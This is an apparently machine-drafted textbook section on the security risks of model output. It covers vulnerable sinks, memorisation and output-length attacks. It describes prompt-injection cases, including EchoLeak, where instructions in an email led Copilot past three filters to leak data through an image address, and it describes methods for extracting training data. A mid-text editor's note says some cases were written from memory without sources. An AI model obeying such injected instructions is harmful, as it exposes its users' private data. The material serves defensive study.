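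SusVibes, from late 2025, tests coding agents on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working solutions for 61 per cent of the tasks, but solutions that were also secure for only 10.5 per cent, so roughly five out of six working solutions were insecure. The benchmark deliberately uses only tasks on which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, so the result does not estimate how often agents write insecure code in everyday programming, or show that people would have done better.

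Both benchmarks tested models that have since been replaced, so their rates should not be read as current. The gap between working and secure code is the more durable finding, because a newer model can pass more functional tests without writing more secure code.

### False headlines on locked phones

Some systems publish generated text directly, so false text can do harm without any other software acting on it. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that used generative AI to condense several notifications into a line or two. One summary, displayed as if it came from BBC News, contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

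The correct headlines were in the model's input, so missing knowledge does not explain this error. Kalai and colleagues distinguish output that contradicts the input from output that contradicts the outside world, and counting how often a fact appears in the training data is little help with the first kind. No editor at the BBC saw the false summary before readers did. In January 2025, after further false summaries, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps.

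---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section.

I left out react-codeshift, HalluSquatting and Unit 42's invented domains because the supplied pages didn't cover them.

I wrote about BaxBench, SusVibes and the Apple case from memory, without supplied pages, and they have no markers. They need to be checked against primary sources before publication.

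## Generated text that other software runs, displays or parses

Apple's false headlines could do harm only when somebody read them, but a lot of generated text goes to a program first. To answer the customer with the broken lamp, the mail-order firm's assistant might write a database query that finds the order, HTML that displays it and a call to the payment system. Using any of these without checking it first is called improper output handling.

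OWASP, a community of security practitioners, publishes lists of common software risks. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* explains that users can influence a model's output through their prompts, so passing that output to other software unchecked is like giving them indirect access to whatever it controls. The entry separates this from overreliance, or trusting a model's answers too much. A true reply can still contain characters that a browser treats as code.

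Cleaning the text once, as it leaves the model, is not enough, because the same character means different things depending on where the text is used. The apostrophe in "O'Brien" is harmless on a web page but can mark the end of a text value in an SQL query. In a command shell, the ampersand in the shop name "Lamps & Shades" ends one command and starts another. OWASP therefore recommends encoding output according to where it is going. For a web page, for example, the application writes "<" as "&amp;lt;" so that the browser displays the sign instead of starting a tag.

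Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counted how often each kind of sink is involved. They took 230 open-source components from Huntr, which pays people to report flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities recorded for them in public databases. Five researchers traced how an attack on each would work. Only 116 of the vulnerabilities involved language models, and only 41 needed a model's output or decisions as a step in the attack. A file-handling bug in a chatbot's web interface doesn't count toward the 41 if an attacker can exploit it without the model generating anything. The resulting dataset is called LiLCVE, after "LLM-in-the-loop" and CVE, the catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities.

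| What the software does with the output | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 | LangChain, CVE-2023-29374 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12911 |
| Lets it choose or configure a tool's action | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server, CVE-2025-5273 |
| Displays it | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, CVE-2024-3402 |
| Parses it or routes it to a handler | 3 | vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 |

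### Code and expressions

Language models used to be poor at arithmetic, so LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on these models, used Python for calculations. When a user asked for 37 × 1,593, the model wrote a line of Python to multiply them. LangChain ran the code with exec, a function that runs any text as a program, and returned 58,941.

The exec function runs any Python program, and users could ask for something other than the maths programs the developers expected. As a result, anyone able to put a question to the application could run code on its server, a flaw listed in April 2023 as CVE-2023-29374. LangChain later replaced exec with NumExpr, a library for numerical expressions. NumExpr suited the task much better, but it soon needed a fix too, because it also passed its input to Python's general evaluator.

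*CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a similar flaw found two years later in Langroid, another toolkit. One of Langroid's agents answers questions about a collection of documents, and its plan for an answer can include a calculation on a table, such as the average price of all lamps. Langroid passed the expression the model wrote for this calculation to the eval function of pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Because eval could do more than calculate averages, an attacker might get the agent to run commands on the host computer.

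Langroid's repair differed from LangChain's. Version 0.53.15 kept the evaluator but put a filter in front of it to stop "the most common attack vectors", and the developers added warnings to the documentation. The release handled a related flaw in Langroid's table agent the same way, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025). In February, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported in *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) that a bypass of the table agent's filter again let attackers run arbitrary code. It rated the flaw critical. NVD lists every version before 0.59.32 as vulnerable.

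An evaluator that supports only the useful expressions is easier to secure than a general evaluator behind a filter, because the filter has to recognise every dangerous expression, including those nobody has thought of yet. For averages and counts, a developer could skip the expression and let the model pick an operation and a column from two short lists.

### Database queries

LlamaIndex, which connects language models to collections of data, passed the model's SQL straight to SQLite, a database engine that keeps each database in a file. Its developers expected the SQL to fetch data, but SQLite also has a command that attaches a second database and creates its file if none exists. An attacker who got the model to write this command could create files on the server.

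The developers fixed this with SQLite's authorizer, a function that the database engine calls before it carries out an action. The authorizer now blocks attempts to attach databases but still allows ordinary reads. Ma and colleagues also had an AI coding agent attempt the repair. The agent's patch searched the query for forbidden words, so it also rejected harmless queries, such as those with a column called "attach".

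Queries that only read can also go wrong. Suppose that customer 1207 of the mail-order firm asks, "What is still on its way to me?" and that the firm's table of orders contains these rows:

| order_id | customer_id | item | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4821 | 1207 | lamp | delivered |
| 4822 | 1388 | kettle | shipped |
| 4830 | 1207 | shade | shipped |

The model writes

`SELECT order_id, item FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 1207 AND status = 'shipped'`

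and the database returns order 4830, the shade. On another run the model may leave out the condition on the customer, and then the database also returns the kettle, which belongs to a stranger. This needs no attacker, and the query is perfectly valid SQL.

The firm could add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "Always filter by customer and never change any data." This makes bad queries less likely, but the database doesn't enforce the instruction and runs whatever SQL it receives. If the instruction reduced bad queries to 1 in 10,000 and the assistant wrote 50,000 queries a day, the firm would still average five bad ones a day. Text from an attacker could raise the rate again.

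Parameters take the decision away from the model. A developer writes the query once, with question marks in place of the values:

`SELECT order_id, item FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ?`

The model now supplies only the status, "shipped". The application takes the customer number from the login, so the model can't get it wrong. If the model outputs SQL as the status, the database looks for orders with that text in the status column and finds none.

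OWASP recommends parameters for all database operations that involve a model's output, but parameters can stand only for values, not for table names or the choice of conditions. When a manager at the firm asks which lamps people returned most often last winter, no developer has prepared a query, so the model has to write the query's structure itself, and parameters offer little protection.

Database permissions still help in that case. The firm can create a view, a virtual table that shows selected rows and columns, and give the assistant an account that can only read this view. A command to delete orders then fails with a permission error, whether it came from an attacker, a misunderstanding or an unlucky choice of token. For customers, the firm can limit the view to the orders of whoever has logged in. The faulty query without the customer condition then returns only the shade. SQLite has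 no user accounts, so there the authorizer has to restrict access.

Neither measure ensures that the answer is correct. If the model's query searches for the status "sent" but the firm uses "shipped", the assistant will tell the customer that nothing is on its way. A read-only query can also be slow enough to delay everyone else's, so the firm needs a time limit too.

### Actions through tools

The third kind of sink takes a value such as a file path from the model, rather than code. For example, mcp-markdownify-server converts files for language models into Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. One of its tools returned the contents of whichever file the model named. The developer assumed that the model would name documents its user wanted, but the file path is generated text, so a manipulated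 prompt could make the model name any file the server could read. The tool itself should check each path, and it can refuse any that fall outside a folder the operator has chosen.

OWASP describes a hypothetical case in which a chatbot passes its replies directly to an extension that also has administrative functions. One reply causes the extension to shut down for maintenance. Such a command may be well formed, but the extension did not check whether the chatbot was allowed to issue it on that user's behalf.

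OWASP advises treating the model as any other user. The mail-order firm's payment system should therefore handle the model's output {"order": 4821, "amount": 39.90} as if a stranger had typed it into a web form. It should check whether order 4821 belongs to the logged-in customer, how much the customer paid, and whether the firm has already refunded it. Meta's support assistant changed the email addresses on Instagram accounts without a check of this kind.

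Software can also end up running tool arguments as code. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, describe two security advisories in which an attacker's text influences the arguments the model gives a tool, and the software puts those arguments into an operating system command without restricting them. The file name "lamp & shade.txt" is a harmless example. If the tool pastes this name into a shell command, the shell splits the command at the ampersand. The tool can avoid this by starting the program directly and passing the name as a separate argument, which leaves the ampersand as an ordinary character in the file name.

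### Web pages and terminals

ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with language models, displayed their replies with Gradio, a library for building such interfaces. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers had switched off Gradio's sanitisation, which removes dangerous HTML. They treated replies as content to display, but a browser also runs scripts that it finds in HTML. Because the application stored its conversations, a script in one reply could run again when somebody opened the page later. This is stored cross-site scripting, an old problem on websites that display visitors' comments.

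The repair turned sanitisation back on at the last step before display, which every message passes through. When Ma and colleagues asked a coding agent to fix the same flaw, it sanitised the HTML earlier, in the code that prepares normal messages. Messages that the software had already prepared elsewhere skipped this step, so the flaw remained.

People want tables, headings and code samples in their answers, though removing all formatting would be simpler. A developer can provide most of this formatting safely by having the model write Markdown, converting it to HTML with a program that supports only a few harmless tags, and escaping everything else.

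Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, have a similar weakness. They interpret ANSI escape sequences, control codes that colour text, move the cursor or overwrite existing text. A coding assistant that prints a model's reply unchanged may therefore display something different from what the model wrote. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the latest OWASP list now explicitly covers terminals and code editors that interpret these codes. A program can avoid the problem by stripping control characters or printing them in visible form.

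### How a displayed image can leak data

A page can send data out without running any script. To show a picture from another website, the browser sends that site a request containing the picture's address, and an address can contain almost any text. For years, marketing companies have put a tiny image with a different address in each copy of an advertising email, so they can tell from the request for the image who opened the email.

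If a model's reply includes an image whose web address contains a customer's phone number, displaying the reply sends the number to whoever runs the site hosting the image. The customer doesn't have to click on anything and may see only a broken picture. A link can carry the same data, but it sends the data only if somebody clicks on it or the application automatically fetches a preview.

An attacker can use this only if the model's input contains both private data and the attacker's text, and the application loads images from outside. The last condition is easy to overlook because browsers normally load images. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* describes a security test in which a chat page displayed a remote image that the testers had told the model to include.

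All the conditions were present in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats, so its input includes private data, and anyone can add to that input by sending an email. When an employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. Instructions in the email led the model to output an image address containing some of that material, and the employee's browser requested the image.

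Copilot already had a filter for injected instructions, another that removed outside links from its answers, and a limit on which sites the page could load images from. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

The most thorough fix is to load no remote images in generated replies, or only those whose complete address the application created. Where that is too strict, OWASP recommends a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load a page's scripts, images and other material. The browser enforces the policy regardless of how an address got into the page, so it still works when a text filter misses something. The permitted sites must not forward requests to other sites. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition also lists renderers that automatically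 fetch outside resources as a way for data to leak.

### Parsers

Even a parser, whose job is only to sort text into fields, can be vulnerable. The flaw CVE-2025-9141 was in the parser that vLLM, a program for serving models, uses for tool calls from the model Qwen3-Coder. The model writes each argument as text, and the parser has to convert "3" into a number and "[3, 5]" into a list. If the parser didn't recognise the type given in the tool's description, it passed the text to Python's eval, which runs text as code.

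The developers assumed that the text would be a plain value such as "3", which eval converts to the number 3. But eval also computes "2 + 1" and runs any function that the text calls. An argument in a tool call could therefore run code on the server that hosted the model, which may also be handling other people's requests. The fix replaced eval with a function that accepts only constants, such as numbers, strings and lists of them, so it rejects "2 + 1".

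An application developer could have checked every tool call carefully and still had this problem, because the damage occurred during parsing, before the checks ran. Model output is untrusted as soon as it is generated, including while the parser is preparing it for those checks.

### Why these flaws are hard to repair

Ma and colleagues tested how well AI systems repair the flaws in their dataset. They combined five repair programs with four models and counted a patch as successful only if it stopped several variants of the attack and left normal functions working. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8 per cent of the 41 flaws that need a model, compared with 36.6 per cent of the other 75. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Stronger models have appeared since, so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

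Repair rates varied by sink. The best combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving code or expressions, which are usually easy to locate by a call to exec or eval. No combination repaired more than two of the seven query flaws or two of the seven tool flaws, and 15 of the 20 combinations repaired no display flaws, though there were only four to repair. Display, query and tool flaws are probably harder because the patch has to block some HTML, queries or actions while letting very similar ones through.

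The human developers' repairs were also larger than usual, changing a median of 43 lines of code, against 14 for the other 75 flaws, mostly within a single file. Of the AI patches that failed, 27 to 44 per cent, depending on the program, left some variant of the attack working, and 11 to 25 per cent broke something harmless. The researchers attribute many of these failures to patches that filter the output by its surface form, for example by searching SQL for forbidden words, when the danger arises where the database or browser acts on it.

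The experiment used fixed malicious outputs instead of a live model. This is a sensible way to test whether a sink is safe, but it can't measure how often a model would produce such output.

### Old weaknesses, reached in a new way

These flaws come from old mistakes. Programmers knew long before chatbots that they should not pass untrusted text to eval. Shifat and colleagues also found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness when they searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms connected with language models. Most of the 295 advisories they found classify the weakness using CWE, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Code injection was the most frequent, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), with 22 each.

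LiLCVE looks more alarming. Of its 41 vulnerabilities, 27 (65.9 per cent) fall into four categories of injection and execution flaws, and 21 (51.2 per cent) are rated critical.

Both findings can be true, because a group of flaws can consist entirely of familiar types and still contain an unusual share of the worst ones. In the GitHub advisories, LiLCVE's four categories make up at most 68 of 295 cases, or 23 per cent. Code, command and SQL injection occur 24, 22 and 11 times. The fourth category, general injection, isn't among the ten most frequent, so it occurs at most 11 times. Much of the difference comes from how the two teams chose their cases. Shifat and colleagues included any advisory that mentioned a relevant term, even if the fault was a slow text search in a supporting library. Ma and colleagues kept a flaw only if the attack went through a model. Such an attack usually needs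 a sink that does something with text, so their definition almost guarantees a high share of injection flaws.

It also raises the severity. A flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server scores high in CVSS, the usual rating system, however the code got there. The boundary between ratings is also less firm than the percentage suggests. GitHub scored the Langroid flaw from May 2025 at 8.1 (high) after adjusting for the absence of any reported exploit. Without that adjustment, the same assessment gives 9.3 (critical). Neither score measures how many people have been attacked.

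The absence of a new class is also a weaker finding than it seems, because people who file advisories choose from a list of existing classes. MITRE has added a few for language models, including CWE-1426 for failing to validate generated output and CWE-1427 for prompt injection. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) mentions CWE-1427, but neither class is among the ten most frequent in the advisories. People may prefer the older labels, and "code injection" is accurate for a flaw like Langroid's, although it leaves out the model's role.

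Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories whose packages had some connection with language models, and classified them by hand using OWASP's 2025 list. Improper output handling applied to 12, and 10 of these also involved prompt injection. The overlap makes sense because injection gets the attacker's text into the output, and software that handles the output carelessly lets that text take effect. Many code scanners look for paths from untrusted input, such as a web form, to dangerous functions such as eval. A team that uses one should check that it also treats the model's output as untrusted input.

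This risk has fallen in OWASP's ranking, but a rank depends on the other nine entries, so it can drop while the number of flaws stays the same or grows. OWASP's *LLM02* ranked it second, under the name "Insecure Output Handling". It was fifth in the 2025 edition and is last in the edition OWASP (2026) published in August. According to Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the new ranking and a collection of 7,714 incidents the rest. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent.

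The samples are too small to show how common the problem is. Twelve cases in 100 are consistent with a true share of roughly 7 to 20 per cent. Even if the 41 flaws in LiLCVE were a random sample, the true share of critical ones could be anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. They are not a random sample, because they come from components on a bounty platform and the researchers left out unclear cases. Both studies also cover only disclosed flaws in open-source software, so neither could have included EchoLeak, which was in a commercial service. For the same reason, the four display flaws in LiLCVE do not show how often commercial assistants leak data through images.

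## Output that reproduces training data

EchoLeak could expose only what Copilot had put into the model's input. A model can also output private or copyrighted material that was not in its input, because it has stored some of its training data closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers call this memorisation.

### Why a model stores some of its examples

Training lowers the loss, −ln p(next token), and can usually do so by fitting the model to patterns that many sentences share, but the digits of a phone number follow no such pattern. If each digit is one token and the model can only guess, every digit has a probability of 0.1 and adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. If the model has stored the number, each digit has a probability near 1 and adds almost nothing. Training therefore pushes the parameters towards storing the number. The loss is calculated the same way for a stranger's phone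 number as for the first decimals of pi, so it does not take privacy into account.

A sentence that appears once among billions in the training data changes the model's parameters only slightly. Each duplicate pushes them in the same direction, so the model is more likely to memorize text that many websites copy. A larger model can memorize more because it has more parameters. The prompt also affects whether the model reproduces memorized text. Thousands of documents contain "you can call me on", but perhaps only one contains the forty words before it, so a prompt that also includes those words is more likely to produce the original continuation.

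Some memorisation is useful, for example when people want a model to quote a poem correctly. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

### How to measure memorised text

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and compares its continuation with the other 50. If all 50 match, the copy is verbatim. A near-verbatim copy may differ slightly, for example by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

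A model that samples its tokens may reproduce a passage on one run and not on the next, so researchers also calculate the passage's probability. By the chain rule, the probability of a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The passage is therefore likely to appear only if almost every token has a probability close to 1. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the passage appears in about 60 per cent of attempts. At 0.9 it appears about once in 194 attempts, and at 0.5 practically never.

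Text can also be predictable without being memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 from entries dated after the data's cutoff. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it matched 7.54 per cent of the old passages and about 1.84 per cent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying could be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only match among the new passages was text that had been in the training data after all.

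They therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if its probability exceeds that of comparable text the model never saw, and if a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. By the first condition alone, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, a figure relevant to whether the model contains the book. Only 12.3 per cent of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage, which is more relevant to what a system might publish. The least likely memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

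### Whole books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They tested overlapping passages throughout each book and counted a passage as extracted if its 50-token continuation had a probability of at least 0.1 per cent. The table uses stricter thresholds and gives the share of each book that lies within such continuations:

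| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
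| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. On average, about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but practically all of *1984* was extractable. The same model produced a nearly complete copy of the Harry Potter book in one continuous run. The 200 books are not a random sample, because the researchers picked half of them, including many popular titles they expected models to have memorised.

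The results support all three causes above. Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more than the 8-billion-parameter version. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, extending the matching context from 50 to 800 tokens raised the extractable share from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. All seven of the largest models had memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. But Llama 3.1 70B yielded 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of about the same size from other companies yielded 3.9 and 5.8 per cent, so choices during training must matter a good deal too.

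These are probably not lucky guesses. On four books published after Llama's training, the same method found nothing above the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

The tests used open models without a chat product's safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long passages from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They did this without bypassing any safeguard in two of the models, but most of their experiments yielded 10 per cent of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced those four, so the result is better evidence that safeguards can fail than of how often they fail now.

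### When image models begin to copy

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training pictures. With a realistic number of these pictures, the network with the lowest possible loss turns noise into copies of them, so a useful model must have a higher loss.

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that Stable Diffusion, a popular model with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images, copied some of those images. They generated 175 million images aimed at the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this produced 94 copies by a strict numerical criterion and 109 by human inspection. The higher count is about one in 3,200 of the targeted images, which were the ones most likely to be copied. Later work cited in the 2026 paper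 found that captions matter about as much as duplication, and that models that take no text copy far less often. This may be because a distinctive caption singles out one image, much as a long context singles out one passage.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied when copying begins by training networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In the main experiment, quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps whatever the number of photographs, while copies began to appear after about 300 steps per photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the model therefore makes good pictures without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000, this period extends to about 3 million steps. By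 the same figures, it disappears at roughly 330 photographs. Doubling the width of the network halved both the steps needed for quality to level off and the steps before copying began.

Larger training sets still delayed copying when every step used all the photographs, so the delay was not because the network saw each photograph less often. The faces were greyscale and only 32 by 32 pixels, and the step counts won't carry over to a commercial system.

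*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) finds the same proportional relationship and concludes that large-scale training ends long before copying would begin. This may be true of a typical picture, but Stable Diffusion's copies show that a few pictures can be exceptions. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) adds that models reproduce parts of their training examples before any whole ones, so a developer who finds no complete copies can't conclude that the model has memorised nothing. The mail-order firm should be most careful if it trains a small model on a few hundred photographs from its suppliers.

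### What a classifier reveals instead

Classifiers also retain traces of their training data. A model usually has a lower loss on records it trained on, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the record was in the training data. Determining whether a record was included is called membership inference. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

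An outsider normally needs to have a record already to ask about it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that go further, such as model inversion, which produces a typical picture of a class, and methods that reconstruct individual examples from a classifier's parameters. These attacks take deliberate work. A language model can print someone's address in an ordinary reply, which is impossible for a spam filter that outputs one of two labels.

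### Publishing output that nobody has read

Vassilev and colleagues report that language models have included email addresses, phone numbers and locations when completing text about people, and that a model may attach such details to the wrong person. Suppose the mail-order firm's assistant ends a reply with a phone number for the courier. The number may be the courier's, a stranger's from the training data, or one the model made up that happens to belong to someone, and the firm can't tell which by reading it. The rates measured on books don't predict how often this will happen, because researchers gave the model the text just before each passage, which customers hardly ever do.

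Copyright risk depends partly on who is legally responsible for the output. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno, a service that generates songs from written requests, in a case brought by GEMA, Germany's collecting society for music. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, the court found that two versions of Suno's model contained six well-known songs in reproducible form. GEMA's requests made clear which songs it meant but specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. The results still contained recognisable elements of the originals, and the court considered the songs too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held Suno responsible rather than the users because Suno had chosen the training data and built the models. It also rejected defences based on American fair use and the European exception for text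 and data mining.

The law is not settled. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* notes that Suno has announced an appeal and that the High Court of England and Wales took a different view of what counts as a copy in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025. A pending EU case against Google may not resolve the question either, because *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court of Justice, treats the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible. The Munich ruling also doesn't decide how much of the liability would fall on a shop that publishes a copied picture in its own advertisement. Unlike Suno, the shop didn't build the model, but it did choose to publish the picture.

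### What the defences achieve and cost

Deduplication, or removing repeated items before training, addresses a known cause of memorisation without slowing the finished model. However, duplicates are rarely identical. Comparing every pair of Stable Diffusion's 160 million pictures would take about 10^16 comparisons, which Carlini and colleagues call computationally intractable, so developers have to use approximate methods. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that systems trained on deduplicated data still produced largely intact copies of training pictures. In text, a famous quotation may remain in a hundred different articles after deduplication. Deduplication also does not help when a model memorises an item that has no duplicates.

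Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any single record. In its usual form, it requires that

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, M is the training procedure with its random choices, and S is any set of possible resulting models. At ε = 0.1, and ignoring the tiny allowance δ, one person's record can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on a training step and adding noise.

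The noise lowers accuracy, and a smaller ε needs more of it, so developers often settle for a large one. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula alone guarantees very little. The formula describes the worst case, however, and the real protection may be much better. They recommend measuring it by planting artificial records in the training data and testing whether the model reveals them. Duplicates also weaken the guarantee. Ten copies of a record at ε = 1 have the same protection as a single record at ε = 10, where e^ε is about 22,000. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates even when they use differential privacy.

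Output matching compares each output with an index of the training data and blocks copies before anyone sees them. It requires no retraining, but the developer has to keep a huge index and search it for every reply. The minimum match length is hard to choose. A filter that blocks any 10-token match will block a lot of ordinary phrasing, as the Wikipedia test suggests, while one that requires 50 tokens will miss shorter items, including every phone number.

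Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages could be extracted verbatim from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57 per cent if small differences were allowed. For some passages, the chance of a verbatim copy was zero, but the chance of a near-verbatim copy was above 85 per cent. A looser filter would catch more near-verbatim copies, but it would also block more text that was not copied.

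Whichever defence a developer chooses, testers need to track individual passages as well as the overall leakage rate. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) warns that the overall rate can fall while a group of passages remains extractable. The mail-order firm can do little of this itself, because it rents its model and has no access to the training data. It can ask the supplier which defences are in place and search the web for similar images before it publishes a picture, although that search finds only originals that a search engine has indexed.

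## Output length and timing: cost, outages and leaks

A typical classifier does about the same amount of work for every input. A system that sorts the mail-order firm's messages into six queues runs its network once per message and returns one label. A language model runs once for every token it generates, until it outputs the end token or reaches a limit. One request can therefore take a hundred times as much computation as another, and anyone whose text reaches the model has some influence over the length of the reply. The reply's size and pace also reveal something about its content, even to an eavesdropper who can't decrypt it.

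The running time of some classifiers also depends on the input. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that skip layers on easy inputs, and attacks that force them to run every layer. But these classifiers have a fixed number of layers, so an attacker can do little more than eliminate the time saved by skipping.

### What a long answer costs

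Companies that sell access to language models usually charge separately for input and output:

cost = a · L_in + b · (L_reason + L_out)

Here L_in, L_reason and L_out are the numbers of tokens in the input, the reasoning and the answer, and a and b are prices per token. Suppose the firm's assistant reads 1,000 tokens and answers in 200, without reasoning. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At these prices, the exchange costs $0.0008. If the answer grows to 20,000 tokens, the cost rises to $0.0305, or 38 times as much. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) gives prices of $60 and $270 per million for one of the most expensive models. At those prices, the longer answer raises the cost of the exchange from 11 cents to $5.46.

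It also takes longer. At the 204 tokens per second that Google DeepMind measured for Gemma 4, the short answer takes one second and the long one 98. All that time the stored intermediate results for every token so far take up memory on the server. By the formula that Wang and colleagues give, each token takes up

2 · layers · heads · d · bytes

where the 2 stands for the two vectors that each attention head stores, d is the length of each vector, and the last factor is the number of bytes per number. A model with 32 layers, 8 such heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes per token. The short exchange ends up holding 157 megabytes and the long one 2.75 gigabytes. A server with 27 gigabytes to spare has room for 171 of the first kind or 9 of the second.

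The operator can't plan memory use exactly, because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that a request that fits when the server accepts it can cause an overflow later, because its memory use keeps growing while it runs.

### Why some output doesn't stop

If the end token had the same probability q at every step, the average answer would be 1/q tokens long. A q of 0.005 gives 200 tokens, and a q of 0.00005 gives 20,000. In real text the probability changes from step to step, but anything that keeps it low makes the answer long.

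Repetition can keep a model from ending its output. Once a phrase has appeared several times in the context, another repeat becomes more probable and an ending less so, and the model can get stuck in a loop. An attacker can provoke such a loop, but it also happens by accident, especially with greedy decoding. Gu and colleagues describe a repetition-based attack whose outputs reached more than 90 per cent of the maximum length, compared with about 20 per cent for older methods that tried to suppress the end token directly. Poisoned training data can also prevent outputs from ending, as can a bug in the serving software, such as checking for the wrong end token.

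A runaway answer often stops only when it reaches a length limit that somebody set without much thought. Gu and colleagues cite a study of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation.

A model's reasoning can become very long without repeating itself. Kumar and colleagues placed unrelated problems in material that a model looked up to answer a question. The model worked on those problems too, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions, and still answered the original question correctly. A user who sees only the answer has no reason to suspect anything. The higher token bill is a sign that something is wrong, but under a flat subscription it goes to the company running the service.

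An operator also cannot easily tell from a request how much reasoning it will take. In the same study, three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on a simple Sudoku.

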